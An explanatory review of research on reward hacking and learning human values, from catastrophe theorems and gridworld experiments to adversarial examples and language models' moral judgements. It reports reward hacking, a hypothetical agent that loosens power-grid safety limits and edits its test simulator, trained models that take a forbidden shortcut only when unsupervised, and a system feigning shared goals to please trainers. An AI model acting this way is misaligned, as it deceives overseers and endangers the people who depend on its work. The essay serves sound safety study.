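In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set out conditions under which the harm would be severe. They consider an agent that knows how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward is *consequentialist*, meaning it depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment.

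A catastrophe can be defined as performance below a safety threshold. An untrained humanoid robot will probably fall over and lie there, achieving nothing but causing little harm. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The threshold is set somewhere between these two levels of performance.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

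bits needed ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and calculated for the most attainable outcome. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the results of pursuing a random objective. The agent often won't be able to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy must identify a long list of alternatives. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a random objective achieves about 0.001, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and a safe proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, while a comparison between two answers supplies at most one.

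The theorem's most questionable premise is that rewards for different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups and assuming that learning generalises perfectly within each group and not at all between groups. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but they assume that reaching some outcome in a group is as hard as reaching any particular one. If a reward model could learn that a broad group such as "the power grid keeps running normally" is safe, and a capable agent could nearly always achieve it, p would be close to 1 and the same calculation would require only about 4 bits. The danger therefore depends heavily on how well learned rewards generalise, which the theorem doesn't establish.

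Suppose a coding agent maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues, whose paper uses a similar example, argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

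They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, given any information at all, some proxy optimised to some limited degree will do better than an agent that knows nothing. The proof doesn't show how to find that degree. The catastrophe theorem also doesn't directly cover a chatbot whose developers stop training early and then freeze it, since such a system isn't explicitly maximising an objective while in use. The paper leaves open whether frozen systems are safe.

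### Language-model agents in small worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested how language models behave when the reward differs from what the designer wants. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text. Some puzzles have an observed reward, which the agent can earn, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted.

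In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track. It earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. The researchers first tested existing models without training them on the puzzles or telling them the goal. They then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on the observed reward.

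| Agent in Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters), after training | About 22 | About 0 |

The trained models are the clearest case of reward hacking. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models did badly on both measures. Afterwards they collected plenty of observed reward by stepping back and forth, but made almost no progress round the track. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models found the trick at once and never tried a full lap. Another reason may be that laps earned little extra reward. In Çağatan and Zhao's results, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps but earned only slightly more observed reward, so training would have reinforced a lap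 only slightly more even if a model had tried one.

In another puzzle, Absent Supervisor, the observed reward penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always penalises it. After training, the largest model still took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, and it earned about 40 points of observed reward and 25 of hidden reward. The team tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves and rewarding more varied output, but none of these fixed the problem.

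The tests without training are harder to interpret, since the models didn't know the goal. GPT-5-mini also got stuck stepping back and forth, yet its average hidden reward was higher than its observed reward. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a misleadingly high hidden reward because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect. The puzzles are tiny and the trained models were small by 2026 standards, so the results show that reward training can create these failures, but not how often it does so in real products.

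### Limiting the damage

Developers most often rely on the drift penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. For a given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. Çağatan and Zhao's models still learned the tricks even though their training included a small drift penalty.

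The penalty can fail altogether when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that the starting model's answer scores above t is 1 ÷ t³, and the highest scores are all errors. Answers scoring above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy could give one of these once in every 100,000 answers and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10, but its KL would be only about 0.0003. Nearly all its answers would be no better. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL could raise the average by at most 0.024.

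Kwa and colleagues found no sign of this in the reward models they tested. When they searched for text that one of the models would score extremely highly, the best they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Capping the reward would also rule out extreme scores, but a cap can misstate the goal. For example, an agent that trades shares would have no incentive to limit a loss beyond the cap.

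Early stopping works if developers know when to stop. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues could find the peak by checking the gold model, but a company would instead have to keep collecting human judgements of the system's latest answers. As a rough guide, Aouad and colleagues' formula lets the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data would justify only about 0.7 more KL.

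Using several reward models can expose errors that they don't share. In the example at the start of this section, suppose two reward models each overrate one answer in 1,000, independently, and the developer uses the lower of their two scores. Both would overrate only one answer in a million. If they learned the same mistake from the same data, the second model wouldn't help. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of groups of reward models, one of which concluded that they reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Training against many plausible rewards has the same weakness when every candidate leaves out the same thing.

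Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting a system's capability by keeping it near its starting policy or restricting how long it learns from its environment. This gives up some of the appeal of advanced AI, such as being able to reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it ourselves. They also want research on updating the reward as people watch the agent act. Skalse and colleagues suggest using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before anyone deploys it.

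## Whether learning values is like learning to recognise faces

How much harm hard optimisation does depends on how accurate the learned reward is. Some researchers expect learned rewards to become very accurate, because neural networks have already learned concepts that nobody could write down, such as what a human face looks like. Their argument has four premises:

1. People can recognise what they value, so they can label examples of it.
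2. A neural network can learn the concept behind the labels, including parts that nobody thought to mention.
3. The learned concept stays accurate when a system uses it to choose among a huge number of possible actions.
4. The system acts on the concept.

Success with faces is mainly evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept from examples. Most of the dispute is about the other premises.

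### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard made an early version of the argument in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), which proposed the machine that Soares criticised for favouring happy-looking puppets. Hibbard distrusted written rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could search them for loopholes. Hibbard proposed instead that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their source of reward. Hibbard warned against rewarding machines for a single number such as average happiness, since a machine might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

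Even people can't reliably tell from a face whether someone is happy. Krotoski's *The devil's in the data when it comes to human emotions* reports that a review of more than 1,000 studies found facial expressions don't consistently reveal what someone feels. In an older test reported by Digital Trends, people correctly identified emotions from faces 73% of the time on average. A machine that read faces as well as people do would still often be wrong about feelings.

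Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, made much the same objection before Soares. He argued that if the smile recogniser also responded to tiny pictures of smiley faces, a very powerful machine could fill the galaxy with them. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called this contradictory, because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

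Hibbard was right that such a machine could tell a smiley from a person. But in the 2001 design, engineers freeze the smile recogniser before the machine becomes that capable, so the machine might be able to tell the difference and still receive reward for making a smiley. Hibbard had already changed this part of the design. A 2006 message, *Two draft papers*, points to a 2004 version in which the machine keeps learning to recognise happiness, guided by whether people agree with its judgements.

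In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard that telling two images apart only requires comparing their pixels, but deciding which of them counts as a smile requires a concept. Many concepts fit the same examples, as with the data set that couldn't separate happy people from things that look happy. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide those forms into smiles and non-smiles. No realistic number of examples could narrow these down to one, so which concept a program learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of its learning method to favour some concepts over others.

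This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it applies equally to cats and cars, which networks have learned to recognise in new photographs. Their inductive bias must therefore resemble ours at least roughly for the kinds of picture they are usually given. Questions that the examples never covered are harder. Yudkowsky pointed out, for example, that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece contain no information about whether switching off someone's life support is murder.

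Hibbard's machine would have a bad goal even if it recognised smiles perfectly, because it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard later acknowledged a similar flaw, that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard considered the argument about smiley faces moot after that, but in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* still thought others were too pessimistic about whether machines could learn human values.

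### A missing value and a missing nose

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single component of human values could make the future worthless. A mind with nearly all our values but no equivalent of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not actual discoveries, would settle for the feeling. Yudkowsky didn't claim that every omission would be this bad, only that several would.

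Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that Yudkowsky's examples show what happens when someone sets a component of value to zero, but reveal little about smaller errors. Human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose is obviously wrong. Yet programs that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. Grace looked at a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist, and almost none had anything blatantly wrong, although one was made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. A system that learns from plenty of data is unlikely to make either mistake.

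A small calculation shows how Yudkowsky and Grace could both be right. Suppose the worth of a future is √(novelty × comfort), and a system has 100 units of effort to divide between the two. An even split is best and produces a future worth 50. A system that had learned slightly wrong weights, novelty^0.4 × comfort^0.6, would split its effort 40 to 60 and produce a future worth 49. A system that had left out novelty would put all its effort into comfort and produce a future worth 0.

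Grace writes *d* for the distance between the values a system learns and the ones its trainers intended. *d* need not be zero, because people's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection. A system's values could therefore be slightly different from the intended ones and still fall within the range of human values. Grace expects *d* to shrink with more data, but says it could become arbitrarily large if training accidentally produced a system that has quite different goals and pretends to share ours. An image generator's realistic portraits are no evidence against this possibility, since an image generator has no goals to hide.

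A single distance also doesn't show where the errors are. In the calculation, the weights are slightly wrong everywhere and the loss is small. The reward model that overrated one answer in 1,000 also had a tiny average error, but hard selection picked exactly the answers it overrated.

### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Nate Soares objected to Grace's analogy because the portraits are typical faces, whereas a system pursuing a goal looks for the outcome that scores highest. The website used a *generative adversarial network*, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. Training pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator classifies as real. Afterwards the generator alone can produce images of ordinary-looking people. Soares said that if someone instead searched all possible images for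 the one that the network scored as most face-like, the result would be a monstrosity.

Image classifiers do fail in this way. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on "fooling images", which a classifier confidently assigns to a particular class even though people can't recognise anything in them.

Defenders of the analogy replied that Soares had described the wrong procedure. Image generators produce plausible images and steer them towards a written prompt, rather than looking for the most face-like image possible. A planning system could likewise generate plausible plans and use its learned values to steer towards the better ones, rather than looking for the highest-scoring plan. Critics answered that this sacrifices quality for typicality. That matters little for portraits, because people usually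 want a fairly typical face. But people would want an advanced system to find plans unlike any in its training data, such as a cure that nobody has thought of. The drift penalty in RLHF involves the same compromise.

A narrower defence is more convincing. Grace was answering a claim about missing components, and noses in generated portraits are good evidence that learning from data doesn't drop important parts of a complicated concept. This remains true even if someone can fool every face detector. Some defenders also doubt that safe AI needs a measure of value that could withstand unlimited search. Whether safe AI needs one depends on how hard the system searches, and realistic portraits provide no evidence about that.

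### Judging whole outcomes

In discussing Grace's essay, Ronny Fernandez and the researcher Ege Erdil identified a problem with the labels. People judge almost perfectly whether a picture shows a face, but they are much worse at judging whether a plan will turn out well or whether an outcome is as good as it looks. For example, a guard who checks by camera that a diamond is still in its room could be looking at a photograph taped over the lens. A system that learned from such judgements would learn what looks good to people, including outcomes they would reject if they understood them, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

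Chess shows how much the quality of the labels matters. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play better than any human from the results of games against itself, although it also searched through possible moves. This undermines a comparison in "Magical Categories", where Yudkowsky likened Hibbard's plan to the naive hope of creating a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games. But the rules of chess determine who won every game, and nothing comparable determines whether a plan to reform a health service was a good one.

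One reply is that people make mistakes about faces too, so the difference is only a matter of degree. A better reply uses Grace's own standard, which is whether a future shaped by AI would be worse than one shaped by other people, who would rely on the same flawed judgement. This reply works if the machine exploits the flaws no more than people do. But a machine that compares millions of plans will find many more that merely look good than a committee that considers three.

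Erdil also pointed out that mistakes in image generation do little harm. If one portrait in a million is grotesque, developers can throw it away and improve the generator. They may not have that opportunity with a system whose decisions have irreversible effects.

### Patterns that people don't notice

Adversarial examples offer evidence about what networks learn when they label pictures correctly. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a system misclassify it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, explains why these are easy to make. To train a network, developers calculate how a small change to each of its internal settings would affect its error. The same calculation works for each pixel of a picture. An attacker can therefore find many tiny changes that together turn the network's answer from "bird" to "bicycle", while a person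 still sees a bird.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these failures can come from patterns that do predict the right label. Consider a network that separates cats (y = +1) from dogs (y = −1), using features that each give a picture x a number f(x). A feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

and it is *robust* if it stays useful after the worst small change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

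average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose ear shape averages 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.1, while a faint texture averages 0.5 and an attacker can lower it by 0.9. Both features help with ordinary photographs, and ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network will use both. Under attack, ear shape still averages 0.7, but the texture averages −0.4 and points to the wrong animal.

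To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training photographs so slightly that people would barely notice, but enough to make an existing classifier assign them to a different class. They then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the photographs looked ordinary but had the wrong labels, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. They trained new networks on these photographs alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

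| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for a whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. In the last row, the visible shapes were consistently paired with the wrong labels. For example, every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that relied on those shapes would have labelled dogs as cats in the test. The networks scored 43.7%, so they must have learned largely from patterns that people don't notice.

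Later work complicates this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) singles out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network and don't directly use any predictive pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the hidden patterns are entangled with visible ones, so the hidden ones may be less alien than they seem. Neither paper undermines the main finding that a network can label pictures correctly using patterns its trainers wouldn't recognise. A network that predicts moral judgements could likewise rely on turns of phrase that usually accompany approval.

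Networks can also go wrong without an attacker. In *shortcut learning*, a system relies on a pattern that works in its training data but isn't the one its designers meant it to learn, like the brightness of the photographs in the story about tanks. Yudkowsky warns that this story may not be true, but other cases are documented. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard image classifier that treated lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the pictures shared textures, colours or backgrounds. Such a classifier can label lizards correctly and still generalise badly from a picture of a lizard to other animals.

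### How far robustness has come

The usual defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*. Developers repeatedly search for the small alteration to a picture that most increases the network's error, then train the network to label the altered picture correctly. In 2018, Yudkowsky predicted that no feasible amount of computing power would remove all the "squiggles", the odd inputs on which a learned concept fails. Paul Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data.

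"Ironing Out the Squiggles" describes a result that favours Christiano. Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained classifiers to resist small alterations to pictures, then looked for somewhat larger ones that still changed the classifiers' answers. These alterations also changed what people reported seeing when they viewed the pictures briefly, while random alterations of the same size did not. The alterations measured up to 30 on a scale where two typical photographs differ by about 130.

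Robust classifiers still make many mistakes, however. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 labelled 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Its accuracy fell to 75.3% when an attacker could shift each pixel's colour values by about 3% of their range.

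Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers sort pictures as people do. They paired up four leading robust classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures on which each pair confidently disagreed, so that one might label a picture "lion" and the other "golden retriever". The search produced 1,008 pictures, and 60 people each chose between the two labels for 168 of them. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures generated for its pairs. The majority view of the other participants matched a person's choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

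The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem, because the average across the four had to be 50%. People always chose between the labels of two classifiers that disagreed, so each choice matched exactly one of them. A classifier with human-like categories could still have scored far above the others. In the researchers' simulations, one scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which would have left the others well below 50%, but none of the four came close to that score.

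A better measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in creating the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that did better on standard robustness tests did not agree measurably more with participants. The gap between classifiers and people is probably smaller for everyday photographs, since these pictures were unusual by design. But adversarial training only teaches a network to ignore small changes to real photographs. It gives no direct guidance about pictures that differ more from real photographs, even though people often still agree on what those pictures show.

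A reader of "Ironing Out the Squiggles" pointed out that adversarial training would be harder to apply to values. Developers can assume that a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after every pixel changes slightly. They have no such rule for outcomes, because a small change can reverse what people think of one, as when the word "not" is added to a contract. They would have to ask people about each unusual case, which is slow, and people's judgement may have weak points too.

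Grace's analogy was about networks that generate pictures, which may learn more human-like concepts than ordinary classifiers do. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used image generators as classifiers and found that they relied on shape rather than texture, much as people do, and made similar errors. Nobody has yet shown that image generators would also match people on pictures like those in Reznik and colleagues' experiment.

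### Teaching networks what people find similar

If networks fail because they group things differently from people, developers can try teaching them to group things as people do. A network's *representation* of a picture is the list of numbers it computes internally for that picture, and the network treats two pictures as similar if their numbers are close.

Muttenthaler and colleagues used data from a task in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. The researchers adjusted a large vision model to predict these choices, used it to label many more sets of three, and retrained other vision models on those labels. On pictures from broadly different categories, the models picked the most common human answer 36% to 57% of the time before retraining and 66% to 69% afterwards. Guessing would score 33%, and agreement among people was 62%. In the retrained classifier, lizards moved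 closer to other animals and away from plants.

The retraining also helped with other tasks. When models had to learn each category from a single labelled picture, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that human-like representations improve generalisation. It is weaker evidence that the retrained models would resist an attack, because nobody had searched for pictures that would fool them.

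Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether the same approach helps with values. Suppose a household robot steals sweets and its owner objects. The robot should work out that the owner would also object to stealing money, before it tries. It can do that only if it treats the two as similar. In the simplest case of the paper's mathematical model, the robot knows the owner's scores for two actions and predicts the score of a new one:

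predicted score = s × (score 1 + score 2) ÷ (1 + t)

Here s is how similar the new action is to each known action, t is how similar the known actions are to each other, and 0 is a neutral score. Suppose the owner scored two thefts −2 each, and t is 0.5. If the robot sets s at 0.6, as the owner would, it predicts −1.6 for a new theft. If it sets s at 0.1, it predicts about −0.3 and treats the new theft as nearly harmless.

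People rated the morality of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." A simple learning program chose among 25 of them over 1,000 steps, and after each choice it received a slightly noisy version of people's rating. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback. The program's only advance information about the actions was a table of how similar each pair was, which came from a language model.

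Wynn and colleagues repeated this with tables from many different language models. The more closely a table matched people's own judgements of similarity, the better the program's choices were rated and the fewer immoral actions it took, both while it was learning and on the new actions. The results were much the same when it learned other ratings, including honesty and fairness. But when it learned how difficult people thought an action was, a closer match made no significant difference on new actions. Human-like similarity was also not the best guide when the researchers rewarded the program for the number of characters in a description.

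In separate simulations, they started with a perfect table and gradually corrupted it. Performance fell as the corruption increased, and a bad enough table was worse than none. Since only the table changed, this is strong evidence that the similarities themselves affected performance.

The test was small, with actions from one category of one ethics dataset and ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States. The program chose from a fixed list, so it couldn't invent an action that its learned score would overrate. The experiment supports the claim that human-like concepts make values easier to learn, but it didn't test whether the learned values would remain reliable if the program searched hard for actions that score highly.

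### What good perception supports

A learned concept can be reliable for one use but not another. Suppose a robot has learned from thousands of homes which objects people don't want broken. If it uses that knowledge to choose among a few ordinary routes across a room, Grace's argument is reassuring. The robot probably won't overlook vases, and it may recognise a fragile sculpture that nobody mentioned. If it can instead rearrange the whole house in any way that scores well, it will reach situations unlike any that people labelled, and its success in familiar rooms is much weaker evidence that it will judge those situations correctly. In Lavaland, the terrain classifier worked on familiar ground but sometimes labelled lava as the target.

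Developers can keep a system closer to the reassuring case by limiting its options to ones that people understand and can judge, but the system also has to act on the concept it has learned. Hibbard's design ensured this by using the smile recogniser to reward the machine. A chatbot, by contrast, learns a lot about what people value from ordinary text before anyone has rewarded it for acting on that knowledge.

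## What language models already know about human values

Language models first learn to predict the next token in existing text, and this can incidentally teach them what people approve of. Suppose a story says that Tom smashed his neighbour's vase and walked off without a word, and that the neighbour was furious. The model's loss on "furious" is 3.9 if it gives the word a 2% chance, but 0.9 if it gives it a 40% chance. Training lowers the average loss over a vast amount of text, so it favours anything in the model that helps to predict how people react to damaged property, broken promises and bad excuses.

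Training a model to predict text doesn't give it any one set of values, because it also has to predict what a con man will write next. Later training, such as RLHF, makes some kinds of answers much more likely than others.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made one part of alignment look easier than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger had often illustrated the difficulty of alignment with machines that take a goal too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish is granted by hurling her out of it. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse sets an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. GPT-4 would normally understand what the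 person making the wish and Mickey each wanted.

Barnett's claim was about specification, which here means obtaining a function that judges how good an outcome is. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and would give its judgement when asked. Developers could therefore use the answers of a later model, one that also understood images, as the function. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment as a whole was easy.

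Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the system's preferences, and an accurate predictive model doesn't put it there. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are useful parts but don't address the main obstacle. He acknowledged that he hadn't foreseen GPT-4.

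Bensinger argued that a system could learn to predict what people value without coming to value it too. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will probably make mistakes elsewhere, so training for almost any skill will help to correct it. But caring less about people doesn't make a system worse at astronomy, so training in astronomy wouldn't correct that. Critics answered that developers can penalise bad conduct in training just as directly as bad predictions. Bensinger replied that a system with some unrelated goal would earn the same reward as a well-meaning one if it believed that pleasing its trainers would serve that goal. Such a system is possible, but the argument doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

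Soares objected to the claim about specification itself. He considered it the easy part that a model may know to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thought it was much harder to find goals that would still be good if a powerful system pursued them as hard as it could. He doubted that ordinary people could state such goals directly, though careful people might manage it indirectly, by having a machine work out what they would want after more thought. He thought that using a language model's representation of people instead of the people themselves would probably be worse, because small errors in predicting their further thinking could grow into large differences in the result.

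### Two meanings of "human values"

The two sides were partly talking about different things. Barnett meant the judgements people give when asked. Yudkowsky and Soares often meant what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, which Yudkowsky calls *coherent extrapolated volition*.

A model trained only on books printed in 1700 might almost perfectly match the judgements that readers of the time made about slavery, and so know their values in Barnett's sense. It would still be wrong about their values in Yudkowsky's sense if those readers would have changed their minds after learning more about slaves' lives. Modern text could contain the same kind of mistake, and a test scored against modern opinion can't detect it.

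Barnett had a good answer to part of this. Yudkowsky himself had advised researchers to build systems for limited tasks first, and called even that extremely difficult. A system meant to find a cancer treatment without harming patients needs sound ordinary judgement, but it doesn't need to know what humanity would conclude after centuries of reflection. GPT-4 was real progress for tasks like that, though Soares's worry about hard optimisation still applies to them.

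### Matching people's moral judgements

Researchers were testing moral judgement in language models before GPT-4. The ETHICS benchmark, from 2020, tests models on everyday morality, duties, justice, overall welfare and character. Delphi, released a year later, was built to predict people's ethical judgements on a much larger scale. In both cases, a model succeeded if it gave the same verdict as people.

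Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, also asked for the reasons. They picked 500 ETHICS items that seemed to depend on moral considerations and had three people judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the people's majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Pairs of people agreed on 88.1%, which implies that each person matched the majority of their group of three about 94% of the time on average. Comparing the models with that 94% favors the people, because each person's vote counted toward the majority. On familiar cases, then, Barnett's description of GPT-4 fits these newer models fairly well.

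For everyday morality, people and models also chose which of ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, made an action wrong. They could choose several, so the researchers measured the overlap between two judges as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. For questions about duties and justice, each judge picked one main reason.

| Agreement about reasons | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
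|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Duties (same reason) | 63% | 54% | 77% |
| Justice (same reason) | 73% | 65% | 76% |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that models reach the same verdicts as people but for different moral reasons. The difference is real but modest, since people often disagree with each other about reasons too, and the middle column includes four weaker open models. The reasons a model gives may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

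Larger models aren't always closer to public opinion. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 116 short moral stories that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Each developer's larger and more capable models were further from the American average than its smaller ones. That could be a flaw, or larger models could be applying some moral standards more strictly than the public does.

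In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied broader priorities using 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. Each dilemma came with four possible actions, each expressing a different value, such as security, tradition or kindness. Averaged over all the dilemmas, the priorities of ten models had a correlation of 0.99 with those of 47 Americans as a group (1 is a perfect match). But the people differed widely from one another, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98, while every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or above. American and Chinese models had nearly identical priorities. A model can therefore match the average person closely and still fit many individuals badly. Two language models wrote the possible actions, so some of the agreement may only mean that certain actions were better advice.

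### How consistent the preferences are

If developers are to use a model's judgements as a value function, the judgements have to fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility score to each outcome. The score for outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μx and variance σ²x, which gives

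P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σ²x + σ²y))

Φ converts the result into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. The largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models' preferences also fitted the formula better, and their rankings were more alike.

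Consistent preferences can still be bad ones. To compare how a model valued different groups of people, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to its choices about saving N lives in each country:

utility = a × ln N + b

A model's utility for N lives in a country can be written as a ln N + b. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life there counts as much as ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one nationality over another.

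Asking a model directly what is good gives different answers from a long series of forced choices, so the two methods would produce different value functions. This is a problem for the proposal that developers simply ask the model. The exchange rates also call for some caution, because the fitted curve assigns the same value to going from 1 life to 10 as to going from 100 to 1,000. Few people would endorse that either, and the model may have been reacting to how the options sounded more than weighing lives.

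Models are less consistent when they estimate what a particular person wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to put prices on a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. A traveller who would pay $300 for one flight and $260 for another should be willing to pay $40 to switch from the second to the first. The models' answers broke rules like this by large amounts, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. An assistant that bought flights using such estimates might choose differently depending on how its software phrased the question.

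### Whose values the models reflect

A model that learns from text will learn most about the people who wrote most of it. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson et al. (2026) asked a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had received little further training, to summarise laws, speeches and philosophy from several cultures. Its summaries presented Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration. It summarised United Nations documents more faithfully, perhaps because their drafters had already negotiated wording that many countries could accept.

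The skew toward Western values persisted after developers added more training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of five GPT models with international surveys of values. All five models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought later versions closer to that country's values in 71% to 81% of cases, but did not fully remove the skew.

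Models show a similar pattern when they give advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, about topics such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, framed for users in ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). The advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers, with a gap of 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. However, the models were more deferential than the surveys would suggest about challenging a manager.

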